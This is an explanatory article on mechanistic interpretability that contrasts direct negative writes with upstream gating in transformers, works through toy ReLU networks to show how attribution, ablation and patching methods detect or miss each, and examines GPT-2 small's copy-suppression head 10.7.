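# Two forms of suppression in transformers: subtracting from the output and preventing activation

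## How transformer components write, read and suppress

In a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, suppression means that one component reduces another's effect on the output. It takes two forms. In a direct negative write, a component adds a vector that cancels another component's contribution. In upstream gating, a component changes another component's input so that the second component never makes its contribution. The two can look identical in the model's output, since either can make a word unlikely that the model might otherwise have produced. Their effects on the network's internal activations differ, and researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how trained networks compute their outputs, can find one form while missing the other.

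### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. To compute the scores, the model keeps a vector at each token position. This vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for the token, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each head and each MLP takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. A component "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix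 and "writes" to it by adding a vector, which is itself called a write.

Since components only ever add, the stream at any depth is a plain sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding AI from the Inside* by unrolling the layers one after another:

x = e + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

Here e is the embedding and each w is the vector that one head or one MLP layer writes. At the end the model multiplies x by an output matrix, which has one column u for each token in the vocabulary. The token's logit is the dot product x · u. Because x is a sum, this dot product splits into a sum of terms, so each component adds w · u to the token's logit, and this term can be negative.

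Whatever a component adds to the residual stream stays there until another component adds its opposite. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that this happens. Some neurons have output weights pointing almost exactly against their input weights, and some heads write the negative of what they read. They suspected that these neurons and heads free up space in the stream, because far more components use it than it has dimensions.

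### Attention heads

An attention head does two separable jobs. From the stream at the current position it computes a query, and from the stream at the current and every earlier position it computes a key and a value. The dot product of the query with a key gives that position a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by its own output matrix. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the write at position i is

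Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

where aᵢⱼ is the weight on position j. Queries and keys decide where the head looks. The value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O decide what it writes about the things it looks at.

The second job is linear. Elhage and colleagues point out that, leaving normalisation aside, a transformer made only of attention heads becomes a linear function from tokens to logits if one holds the attention weights fixed at their recorded values. All the nonlinearity is in the softmax. If two positions have equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5. If a vector added to the stream then changes the query so that the second position's score drops by 3, the weights become 0.95 and 0.05. The head now writes little from the second position, although neither the values nor the output matrix have changed. Because the weights still add up to one, it writes more from the first position instead.

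### MLP neurons

An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons, each with a vector of input weights k and an output vector v. The neuron computes its activation m from the dot product x · k and writes m times v. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai et al., 2024) splits a neuron's influence on a token into two factors, v · u, which is fixed, and m, which depends on the text. The neuron raises the token's score if their product is positive and lowers it if the product is negative.

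How m depends on the input differs between models. The original transformer used ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and returns zero for negative ones. GELU and SiLU are smooth variants of ReLU. *Rethinking Neural Nonlinearity as Gating* (2026) describes all three as multiplying the input by a gate that the same input controls. ReLU's gate jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while the gates in GELU and SiLU change gradually, so a slightly negative input produces a slightly negative output. The minimum output is −0.278 for SiLU and −0.170 for GELU.

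Most recent models use gated neurons, which have a second input vector g just for the gate. The most common version, SwiGLU, multiplies SiLU(x · g) by the plain dot product x · k, and the result has no lower bound.

| Neuron type | Activation | Lowest value | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | x · k if positive, otherwise 0 | 0 | the original transformer |
| GELU | GELU(x · k) | −0.170 | GPT-2 |
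| SwiGLU | SiLU(x · g) × (x · k) | no limit | Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5, OLMo |
| GeGLU | GELU(x · g) × (x · k) | no limit | Gemma |

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) explains how the gate input and x · k together determine whether a gated neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. When the gate input is strongly positive and x · k is strongly negative, the neuron subtracts a large multiple of its output vector. When the gate input is slightly below zero, the neuron's output is small and has the opposite sign from what it would have with the gate open. The output vector alone therefore doesn't show whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a token, because that also depends on the activation, which varies with the text.

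### The two forms defined

Let T be the target, with write t, and let S be the suppressor, with write s. Let u be a direction that T promotes, so that t · u is positive. Below, u is usually the output column of some token.

S makes a direct negative write against T if s · u is negative and t is the same as it would have been without S. T is active and writes its contribution to the stream, and the cancellation happens afterwards, in the sum. The token's score falls by exactly the size of s · u. If s is large enough, the score ends up lower than if neither component had written.

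S gates T from upstream if s changes T's input and a nonlinearity in T turns that change into a smaller contribution. The nonlinearity is the softmax if T is a head, and the activation function if T is a neuron. S can suppress the direction u this way even when s · u is zero. Unlike with subtraction, the size of the reduction also depends on T's original input. A ReLU neuron with an input of 0.5 loses its whole activation of 0.5 whether s lowers the input by 2 or by 20, while a neuron with an input of 10 drops to 8 when s lowers the input by 2.

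For a suppressor that comes before its target, both effects fit in one line. With x standing for the rest of T's input, the change that S makes to the score, directly and by way of T, is

s · u + [t(x + s) − t(x)] · u

The first term is the direct write, and the bracket is the effect of S on T. One component can do both at once, in different amounts. The bracket also includes a borderline case, in which s reaches a head only through the values. The attention weights then stay the same, and the head copies a sum that already contains the negative vector. Because this effect is linear, it is better to count it as subtraction passed along than as gating.

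The positions of S and T sometimes determine which form of suppression S can use. S can subtract from T's contribution even if S is in the same layer as T or a later one, because the order of terms in a sum doesn't matter. But S can gate T within a single run of the model only if S comes earlier.

A negative s · u may not be suppression in any interesting sense. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) studied why neighbouring layers in many language models write partly against each other, which earlier work had interpreted as one layer proposing features and the next rejecting the unsuitable ones. The study removed the earlier layer's write from the next MLP's input and measured how the output changed. This separates what the next layer writes along that direction anyway from how much the earlier write reduces it. In the ten gated models examined, 62% to 83% of the gates in the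 middle layers are closed at a given token (the gate input is zero or below). Closed SiLU and GELU gates still let a little through with its sign reversed, and in most of these neurons the output vector points partly along the input vector, so the neuron subtracts a small part of what it reads. Together, these subtractions make the next MLP write against an average direction by 15% to 46% of that direction's size.

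This damping is not selective, since the same layer's write at a different token is damped at least as much. It also seems to come from the shape of the activation function. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of that function, and the average cosine between neighbouring layers' writes went from −0.184 to +0.021. Under the same training with the function unchanged, it ended at −0.170. So we should expect a gated MLP to make a modest negative write along some direction by default. Showing that a component suppresses something in particular takes further evidence, such as a write much larger than this background, or one that appears only when the target has been active.

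### A gate is also a sum

In a transformer, the stream that carries the signal also controls each neuron's gate. The gate opens or closes according to x · g, where x is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote and g is the neuron's gate weight vector. Adding a vector s to the stream changes the gate's input by s · g. A suppressor can therefore close a gate by adding a vector that has a negative dot product with the neuron's gate or input weights, just as it can cancel a score by adding one that has a negative dot product with a vector in the output matrix. Attention scores work in much the same way, with the key in place of g.

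*Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) reports direct evidence that the firing of MLP gates depends on a direction carried in the residual stream. This direction is the average of the normalised stream over a body of text. Removing the stream's component along it releases gate firing, and amplifying that component suppresses firing. The effect scales with the size of the change and is far larger than that of control changes of the same size. It is absent in an untrained copy of the same architecture. Layer after layer keeps supplying the direction through aligned writes, so components write the gates' operating point into the stream.

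A single write can therefore take both forms at once, for different readers. Suppose that earlier components have put 1.5 units of a direction a into the stream, and that S then writes s, which adds −2 units of a. If the output column for "Mary" points along a, the score of "Mary" falls by 2, which is subtraction. Suppose also that a later ReLU neuron has a as its input weights and an output vector that promotes "London". Its input falls from 1.5 to −0.5 and its activation from 1.5 to 0, which means s has prevented it from activating. So the neuron no longer raises the score of "London", even though s has no component in the direction of "London".

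Whether a head suppresses by subtracting or by gating depends on its target, so the same head can subtract from one target and gate another. In practice, many components mainly affect one kind of target, and researchers name them accordingly. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found both kinds of head in a single circuit in GPT-2 small. Some heads lower a name's score in the output, while others write into the queries of later heads and so turn their attention away from a name.

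Layer normalisation provides a third way for a component to suppress others. It rescales the stream before each component and before the output matrix reads it, so a component that increases the stream's norm shrinks the relative contributions of all the others.

### The measurements

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a single logit means little. Researchers usually track the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. Wang and colleagues studied the indirect object identification (IOI) task, whose standard example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

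Direct logit attribution multiplies one component's write by the output matrix to see which tokens it raises or lowers directly. For component c and a token with output column u,

DLA(c, token) = w_c · u

and for a logit difference one puts u_correct − u_wrong in place of u. A last normalisation stands between the stream and the output matrix, and the usual remedy is to hold its scale fixed at the value it had in the actual run, as *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) does. That work looked at prompts that forbid a certain word, and found the attention contributions in layers 25 to 27 turning negative for that word. The method covers only the direct path from a component to the output. The post *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution* shows how this can mislead: in a four-layer model, later components clear away some earlier writes, and direct logit attribution still credits the earlier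 components with an effect that no longer reaches the output.

The remaining methods intervene on the model. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many prompts, and measures what changes. Wang and colleagues preferred the average because later components may rely on the usual level of an output, and because replacing outputs with zero gave noisy results.

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, such as one with different names, and measures what changes. The model recomputes everything downstream, so the measured change combines the component's effects along all routes. Path patching restricts the replacement to chosen routes, such as from one head to the queries of another.

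Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch without running it, by multiplying the change in the component's output by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output. According to Ferrando and colleagues, this method can score every connection in the model with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it treats the network as if it were linear around the original run.

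## The same behaviour built both ways: a worked example

Two networks with one neuron each can show how differently the two forms of suppression respond to the standard measurements. Each network has two inputs, the evidence a and the signal s. The evidence is a number representing everything earlier components have written in favour of some token. The signal is 1 when the suppressor is on and 0 when it is off. The target is a ReLU neuron that stays at zero until the evidence exceeds 1, and the output y is the token's logit.

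Network A: y = ReLU(a − 1) − 3s

Network B: y = ReLU(a − 1 − 5s)

In network A, the suppressor writes −3 to the logit and has no connection to the target, so the only suppression is a direct negative write. In network B, the suppressor writes −5 to the target's input and nothing to the logit, so the only suppression is upstream gating.

At a = 4 with the suppressor off, the target's activation and y are both 3 in each network. With the suppressor on, A computes 3 − 3 = 0. In B, the target's input is 4 − 1 − 5 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. We therefore can't distinguish the networks by their behaviour on these two inputs.

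Other values of a can:

| Evidence a | y with the suppressor off (both networks) | y with it on, network A | y with it on, network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 4 |

The suppressor in A always subtracts 3 from the logit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a similar example, a component that subtracts 1 from the logit of any duplicated name, whatever the other components have written. The suppressor in B removes whatever the target would have contributed, up to a maximum of 5. The networks agree at a = 4 only because the target's contribution there happens to be 3.

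At a = 1, the target would contribute nothing even without suppression. Network A still pushes the logit down to −3, while B leaves it at 0 because a ReLU neuron's output can't go below zero. This test needs no access to the network's internals, but it is harder to run on a real model. The researcher can change a only by changing the prompt, which also changes many other contributions to the logit. She also has to know what the target responds to in order to find a prompt on which it would be inactive even without suppression.

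### The measurements at a = 4, s = 1

The next table shows the standard measurements for the case in which both networks output 0. The first two rows are contributions to y, and the rest are changes in y.

| Measurement | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution, target | +3 | 0 |
| Direct attribution, suppressor | −3 | 0 |
| Ablate the target | −3 | 0 |
| Ablate the suppressor | +3 | +3 |
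| Patch only the path from suppressor to output | +3 | 0 |
| Patch only the path from suppressor to target | 0 | +3 |
| Attribution patching, estimate for ablating the suppressor | +3 | 0 |

Direct attribution shows the conflict in A as two large terms of opposite sign. It shows nothing in B, because the target has an activation of 0 and writes nothing, and the suppressor's write doesn't point along the logit. Zero-ablating the target in B also changes nothing, since its output is already 0.

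Ablating the suppressor raises y by 3 in both networks. In A this removes a −3 from the sum, and in B it lets the target neuron activate. Ablation therefore identifies the suppressor in both cases but doesn't show how it works. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues devised, shows which route the effect takes. If we patch the suppressor's value from a run with s = 0 into the output only, so that the target still receives the value from s = 1, y rises by 3 in A and doesn't change in B. If we patch it into the target only, y doesn't change in A and rises by 3 in B.

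Heimersheim and Nanda warn about a closely related ambiguity. A component may act on the output only through a second component, or it may act on the output directly while the second component reads the same signal and boosts or cancels it. Ordinary patching gives identical results in both cases, but path patching finds a direct connection only in the second case.

The result of activation patching the target depends on the pair of prompts. Suppose the other prompt carries the same evidence but no suppressor signal (a = 4, s = 0). The target's output on that prompt is 3 in both networks. Copying it into the suppressed run changes nothing in A, where the output was already 3, but raises y by 3 in B. If the other prompt instead lacks the evidence but keeps the suppressor on (a = 0, s = 1), the patch lowers the target's output from 3 to 0 in A, which lowers y by 3. In B the target outputs 0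 on both prompts, so the patch does nothing. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, patching identifies only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts. Patching the target in B with prompts that vary the evidence but always keep the suppressor on will therefore show no effect.

The kind of ablation matters for the same reason. The table uses zero ablation, which changes y on a suppressed prompt by −3 in A and 0 in B. Suppose a researcher instead replaces the target's output with its average over a set of prompts, all with a = 4 and half with the suppressor on. That average is 3 in A and 1.5 in B, so on a suppressed prompt this mean ablation changes y by 0 in A and +1.5 in B. Wang and colleagues note that mean ablation removes the information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever is constant. The target's output in A is constant over this set,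 so mean ablation leaves it unchanged.

### When the gradient is zero

Attribution patching estimates the effect of switching the suppressor off by multiplying the slope of y with respect to s by the change in s, which is −1. In A the slope is −3 everywhere, so the estimate of +3 is exact. In B the target's input at s = 1 is −2, where the ReLU is flat. The slope is 0, so the estimate is 0, although the true effect is +3. Starting from the run with the suppressor off only partly solves the problem. The slope in B is then −5, so the method predicts that switching the suppressor on will lower y by 5, when it actually lowers y by 3.

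Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, describe this as one of two common causes of false negatives in attribution patching. They found many such cases among the queries and keys of attention heads in the language model Pythia-12B. A softmax that puts nearly all its weight on one position hardly responds to a small change, even if a large change would move the weight elsewhere. To fix this, they recompute the softmax exactly and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. The same fix works on B, because recomputing the ReLU gives a new activation of 3, and the network is linear from there to y.

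Adding a second-order term to the estimate doesn't help here. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute such a term from the curvature of the output along the direction of the patch. It reduces the error in many real cases, but their error bound assumes a smooth function. A ReLU's flat side has no curvature, so for B the correction is also 0. Their procedure treats an estimate of exactly zero as unreliable and rechecks the component. They also propose splitting the patch into several steps and taking a new gradient at each. With four steps from s = 1 to s = 0, the last two gradients are taken where the neuron is active, and the total is 2.5, close to the true 3.

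With a smooth activation function, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. If SiLU replaces the ReLU in B, the slope at an input of −2 is about −0.09. Attribution patching then predicts that removing the suppressor lowers y by 0.45, but y actually rises by 3.10.

### Ablating both parts at once

A researcher can also test for gating without tracing any paths, by ablating neither part, each part alone, and both together.

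| Ablated | y in network A | y in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Target | −3 | 0 |
| Suppressor | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The interaction term is the effect of the joint ablation minus the sum of the two single effects:

interaction = (y_both − y_neither) − (y_target − y_neither) − (y_suppressor − y_neither)

Here each subscript names what has been ablated. For A this gives 0 − (−3) − 3 = 0, and for B it gives 0 − 0 − 3 = −3.

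In A, ablating the target lowers y by 3 points whether or not the suppressor is present. In B, it leaves y unchanged while the suppressor is present and lowers y by 3 points once the suppressor is removed. The interaction term is the change in y without the suppressor minus the change with it, which is 0 in A and −3 in B.

*Structure is not mechanism* (2026) measures this quantity, which it calls pairwise epistasis, in a real network, DNABERT-2, which was trained on DNA sequences. The two parts are rows in the gated MLP of one layer. Ablating both rows raised the loss by 2.04. The interaction accounted for 2.01 of this, so the two single effects add up to only about 0.03. When the experimenters only partially suppressed the rows, the interaction shrank to about 0.05, so a weak intervention can miss most of it.

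A nonzero interaction shows only that two effects aren't additive, which doesn't by itself prove gating. The rows in DNABERT-2 behave more like two parts that can each compensate for the other. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) classify a component's incoming connections by how their effects combine. They built a toy transformer with two attention heads that feed one ReLU unit, and set the unit up in three ways. The last column of the table below gives the interaction formula's result for each setup.

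| Unit | Output with both heads | With one head ablated | With both ablated | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Network A is an adder with one negative input. Network B is closest to an AND with one input negated, because the target fires only if the evidence is present and the suppressor is absent. But B's interaction term is negative, like that of an OR unit, so the sign alone isn't enough to identify gating. Single ablations help distinguish the two, because ablating either input of an OR unit alone doesn't change the output, while ablating B's suppressor raises the score. Ablating B's target as well removes the whole increase.

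Chen and colleagues ran a rougher version of the test on GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They sorted the connections into the three types by patching, then removed one or two connections into the same component and compared the damage. For the AND type, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For the OR type, removing one did little damage, and for the adder type, removing a second clearly added to the damage. We would expect these patterns if the distinction carries over from toy units to a trained model.

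The interaction test has to use logits because probabilities are a curved function of them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to a logit, which may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. This curvature can make components appear to interact when they don't. Suppose that other components add 2 to y in network A and that the only competing token has a logit of 0. The probabilities are then 0.88 with nothing ablated, 0.27 without the target, 0.99 without the suppressor and 0.88 without either. This gives an interaction of +0.50, although the components in A don't interact.

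Normalisation causes a milder version of the same problem in real transformers, because removing one write rescales all the others. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by repeating the ablated runs with the normalisation factors fixed at their original values.

### Why gating looks like absence

In network B, the target has an activation of 0, a direct attribution of 0 and an ablation effect of 0. A neuron that is unrelated to the token, inactive on this prompt and has the same output weight would also score 0 on all three. A researcher who keeps only components with nonzero scores will drop both neurons, and may conclude that the model has no mechanism for producing this token from this evidence, when the mechanism is complete and one write is keeping the target inactive.

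In network A the output is also 0, but the two terms that cancel are both still in the sum, so splitting up the sum can reveal them. With gating, the target's term never enters the sum, so no method of splitting up the sum can recover it.

Gong and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They consider any score that depends only on a component's activation, the gradient of the output with respect to it, and the effect of ablating it alone, all in the unmodified model. Their example is a model in which a main path supplies some logit vector w, and a backup b supplies w only if the main path is missing:

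logits = base + [q + (1 − q)b] w

Here q is 1 when the main path is present and 0 when someone has removed it. While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. The backup's gradient and ablation effect are therefore both 0, as they are for a component that isn't connected to the output. If the two also have the same activation, every score of this type must rank them equally. Once q is 0, the backup supplies all of w, while the unconnected component still supplies nothing.

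In that example the backup has no effect because the main path is already working, whereas in B the target has no effect because a suppressor has closed it. The argument holds either way, because in both cases measurements of the intact model are the same for a component that could matter and one that couldn't, and a further ablation distinguishes them. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much the effect of ablating a component grows after they remove another part. They also prove that this change equals the sum of all the interactions between the component and the removed part. With a single suppressor there is only one such interaction. Removing the suppressor raises the target's effect from 0 to 3 in B and leaves it at 3 in A.

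The suppressor in B is easier to find than the target, since ablating it alone raises y by 3. But ablating every component of a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often screen with direct attribution or gradients first, and the suppressor in B scores 0 on both. Even a researcher who does ablate it learns only that it lowers the token's score without writing anything against the token. To explain that, she needs the target, which is no longer on her list of candidates.

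### Partly closed gates and suppressors that react

The zeros in the B column depend on the gate being completely shut. At a = 8 and s = 1, the target's input is 2, so the neuron stays partly active. Direct attribution gives the target +2, and ablating it lowers y by 2. Ablating the suppressor raises y by 5, and attribution patching estimates this correctly because the neuron is on the linear part of the ReLU before and after. The interaction is −5. Direct attribution and ablation therefore detect the target, but they make it look like a minor contributor of 2 when it would contribute 7 without the suppressor.

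Smooth gates still let through a small output when they are nearly shut. With SiLU in place of the ReLU, the target in B contributes −0.24 at a = 4 and s = 1, compared with +2.86 when the suppressor is off. Exact zeros should therefore be rarer in models with smooth gates than in the toy network. However, the small output is a poor guide to what the component would contribute if the gate opened, and in this example the two have opposite signs.

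The interaction test can also fail in the other direction. At a = 1, the target in B is inactive with or without the suppressor, so all four runs give 0 and the interaction is 0. An interaction of zero is evidence of subtraction only if ablating each part has an effect.

A suppressor that reacts to its target causes more trouble. In A the suppressor subtracts 3 regardless of what the target does. Suppose instead that it reads the target's output and subtracts the same amount:

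y = t − s × t, where t = ReLU(a − 1)

This is still a direct negative write, because the target stays active and the cancellation happens in the sum. At a = 4 and s = 1 the writes are +3 and −3, just as in A. The other measurements look different:

| Measurement | Fixed subtraction (network A) | Reacting subtraction | Gating (network B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attribution, target and suppressor | +3 and −3 | +3 and −3 | 0 and 0 |
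| Ablate the target | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate the suppressor | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Interaction | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Patch only the path from suppressor to output | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| y when there is nothing to suppress (a = 1, s = 1) | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The reacting suppressor looks like gating in all three ablations and in the test with nothing to suppress. Only direct attribution and path patching, which trace where the suppressor writes, show that it subtracts. This matters in practice because head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is a suppressor that reacts to its target.

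Ablating the target leaves the output unchanged here because the output loses the target's 3 points and regains the 3 points that the suppressor was subtracting. Kramár and colleagues describe this kind of cancellation between a direct and an indirect effect as the other common cause of false negatives. In real models the two effects rarely cancel exactly, and a small error in the estimate of one can then make the estimated total far smaller than the true total.

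Freezing the suppressor resolves the ambiguity. Holding the reacting suppressor's output at the recorded −3 while ablating the target makes y fall to −3, as in A. In B, the same procedure leaves y at 0 because the suppressor wrote nothing to the output.

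## An attention head that subtracts copied tokens: head 10.7 in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers number both from zero, so head 10.7 is the eighth head in the eleventh layer. It is the best-documented example of a language model component subtracting directly from the output.

Wang and colleagues found head 10.7 while looking for the heads that produce "Mary" in the IOI task. For each head, they replaced its output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, but only along the paths to the logits that don't pass through other heads. If a head helps to produce "Mary", this patching should lower the logit difference, which averages 3.56 in the unmodified model. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered it a lot. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so in a normal run these two heads work against the right answer.

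The first three are the name mover heads, which attend to "Mary" from the last position and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position, after the first MLP layer, and passed it through a head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only to that position. For each name mover, the name was among the five highest logits in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they ran the same test on 10.7 and 11.10 with the sign of the head's output reversed, the name was in the top five in 98% of samples, compared with 12% for an average head. They called these two heads negative name mover heads and guessed that they help the model hedge, since a less confident prediction has a lower loss when it is wrong.

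That guess was based on one type of sentence, in which the copied name is always the right answer. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) examines what 10.7 does on ordinary text.

### Copy suppression in three steps

They ran GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, an open replication of its training data, and found that the head mostly follows one procedure, which they call copy suppression. Their example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war".

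1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", a word that is already in the prompt.
2. At the last position, head 10.7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that points against the output column for "love" and so lowers its logit.

The probability taken from "love" goes to the other tokens, including "war". The same thing happens after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where earlier components predict a second "Adobe" but the actual next word is "passwords".

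To see how typical these examples are, McDougall and colleagues looked for the places where ablating the head raised the loss most. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.) The top 5% of places accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of a sample of these, a token from the context met three conditions, one for each step: it was among the ten strongest predictions in the stream just before 10.7, it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They measured the first by multiplying the stream by the output matrix, the second by the attention weights, and the third by multiplying the head's write by the output matrix.

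### The evidence in the weights

A sample of the cases where the head helps most could make it look better than it is. To avoid this, we can test the head's weights in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of text.

To study the head's output, McDougall and colleagues computed, for each token in the vocabulary, the logits that 10.7 would add if it attended only to that token. The results form a square matrix with a column for each attended token and a row for each output token, so each diagonal entry is the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit. If the head subtracts what it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is one of the ten most negative in its column, out of about 50,000 entries.

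Real text gives nearly the same result. When the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases. In many of these cases the head suppressed another token even more, usually a close variant, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons". The tokens the head fails to suppress are mostly function words like "of", "the" and "their".

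McDougall and colleagues used a different matrix to measure which tokens the head attends to. The query input is one token's output column, which is roughly what the stream would contain if earlier components predicted only that token. The key input is a token's embedding after the first MLP layer. For 95.72% of tokens, the diagonal entry was the largest in its row, so a prediction of "love" draws the head to "love" more than to any other token.

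A further calculation suggests that the head responds to a prediction of a token more than to another occurrence of it. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embeddings and for the output, so the number above could also come from a head that matches similar vectors, such as one that looks for repeated words. When McDougall and colleagues repeated the calculation with embeddings on both sides, the diagonal entries stood out much less.

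### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues next removed everything from the head except copy suppression and measured what was left. They replaced the vector that the head writes from each position with its average, except at the 5% of context tokens that the stream predicted most strongly. From each remaining vector, they kept only the part along that token's output column, and only if it was negative.

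They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. As a baseline they ablated the head's direct effect altogether. The share of the effect that copy suppression explains is

1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept) / (divergence with the direct effect ablated)

and it comes to 76.9% on average. In the 1% of cases where the head matters most, it is 88.1%.

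This is a high figure for such a severe cut, but some checks in the paper's appendices make it less impressive. The same procedure recovers more than 50% for many other heads in the last three layers, including heads that don't suppress anything, although none scores as high as 10.7. The result also depends on the measure, since copy suppression recovers 82% of the head's net effect on the loss but only 45% when every change is counted by size, regardless of sign. The head raises the loss in almost as many places as it lowers it, and the copy suppression account does less well where the head is of little use.

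The head reduces the loss mainly through its direct path to the logits. Ablating that path raises the loss by 0.0102, while ablating all the head's indirect paths, through later components, raises it by 0.0016. This is strong evidence for subtraction, because a head that worked mainly by gating later components would show the opposite pattern.

### Easy to find and easy to discard

Direct logit attribution detects this head without any intervention. On the IOI prompt, the head attends to "Mary" and writes against the column for "Mary", so its term in the logit difference is large and negative. The name movers' terms in the same sum are positive, so the conflict is easy to see, as it was in network A.

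A researcher can miss head 10.7 when searching for a circuit, because many methods look for components whose removal harms performance on the task, and removing 10.7 improves performance on IOI. A method that ranks components by their signed effect and keeps only the highest will discard the strongest suppressors. Ranking by the absolute size of the effect would avoid this. McDougall and colleagues warn that attribution methods that find only the positive components will give unfaithful explanations of the model.

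The usual check on a finished circuit may not reveal the omission either. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no negative heads or backup heads. With the rest of the model ablated, the simpler circuit came closer to the full model's logit difference, within 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. The simpler circuit proved clearly incomplete only when they also removed groups of heads from both the circuit and the full model.

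A narrow task also gives the wrong impression of what the head is for. In IOI, the right answer is always a word that earlier heads have copied from the prompt, so copy suppression always makes the prediction worse. On OpenWebText, copied words are often wrong, and the head improves predictions on average.

### The prediction that triggers the head

Head 10.7 responds to what it suppresses. It computes its query from the residual stream, which by layer 10 contains the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. McDougall and colleagues tested this dependence by replacing only the name movers' input to the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, with activations from sentences with three unrelated names. The negative heads then no longer attended much more to "Mary" than to the first "John". The difference was 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. When they instead added more of 9.9's output to the query input,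 the negative heads attended more to "Mary".

So the head subtracts less from "Mary" when the name movers stop promoting "Mary". Suppose, for illustration, that the name movers add 5 to the logit difference and that 10.7 subtracts 3 times its attention weight on "Mary". At a weight of 0.6, it subtracts 1.8. If ablating the name movers lowers the weight to 0.1, it subtracts only 0.3. The logit difference then drops by 3.5 instead of 5, so the name movers seem less important than they are. In the real model, this reaction in 10.7 and 11.10 makes up 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated.

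Head 10.7 can't respond to the output of the third name mover, 10.0, because both are in the same layer, but it still subtracts from the logit that 10.0 raises. Head 11.10 is in the next layer and can respond to all three name movers.

The same reasoning applies between the two suppressors. Once 10.7 has weakened the stream's prediction of "love", 11.10 should attend to "love" less. The loss figures support this. Ablating all of 10.7's indirect paths raises the loss by 0.0016, but ablating all except the path to 11.10 raises it by only about 0.0008. Head 10.7 thus takes part in both forms of suppression. It subtracts from what the name movers contribute, and it limits 11.10's activation by weakening the signal that 11.10 attends to.

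Despite the 95.72% figure, it isn't fully clear what triggers the head. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed its attention using only the predicted token's output column, they recovered 25% of its effect. Adding related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. In IOI, the part of the name movers' output that is perpendicular to the column for "Mary" contributes slightly more to the head's preference than the part along it, and nobody yet knows what the perpendicular part represents. McDougall and colleagues also say they can't predict precisely when the head will suppress or by how much. The activity of such a head also varies between similar tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects and lists the activation of a negative mover head in IOI among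 the few major differences.

### Why models learn such heads

Most attention heads make the model's prediction sharper, so it seems odd that training would produce one that counteracts the others. McDougall and colleagues measured each head's direct effect on the entropy of the output, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. Head 10.7 raised the entropy, as did the other negative heads, 11.10 and 8.10.

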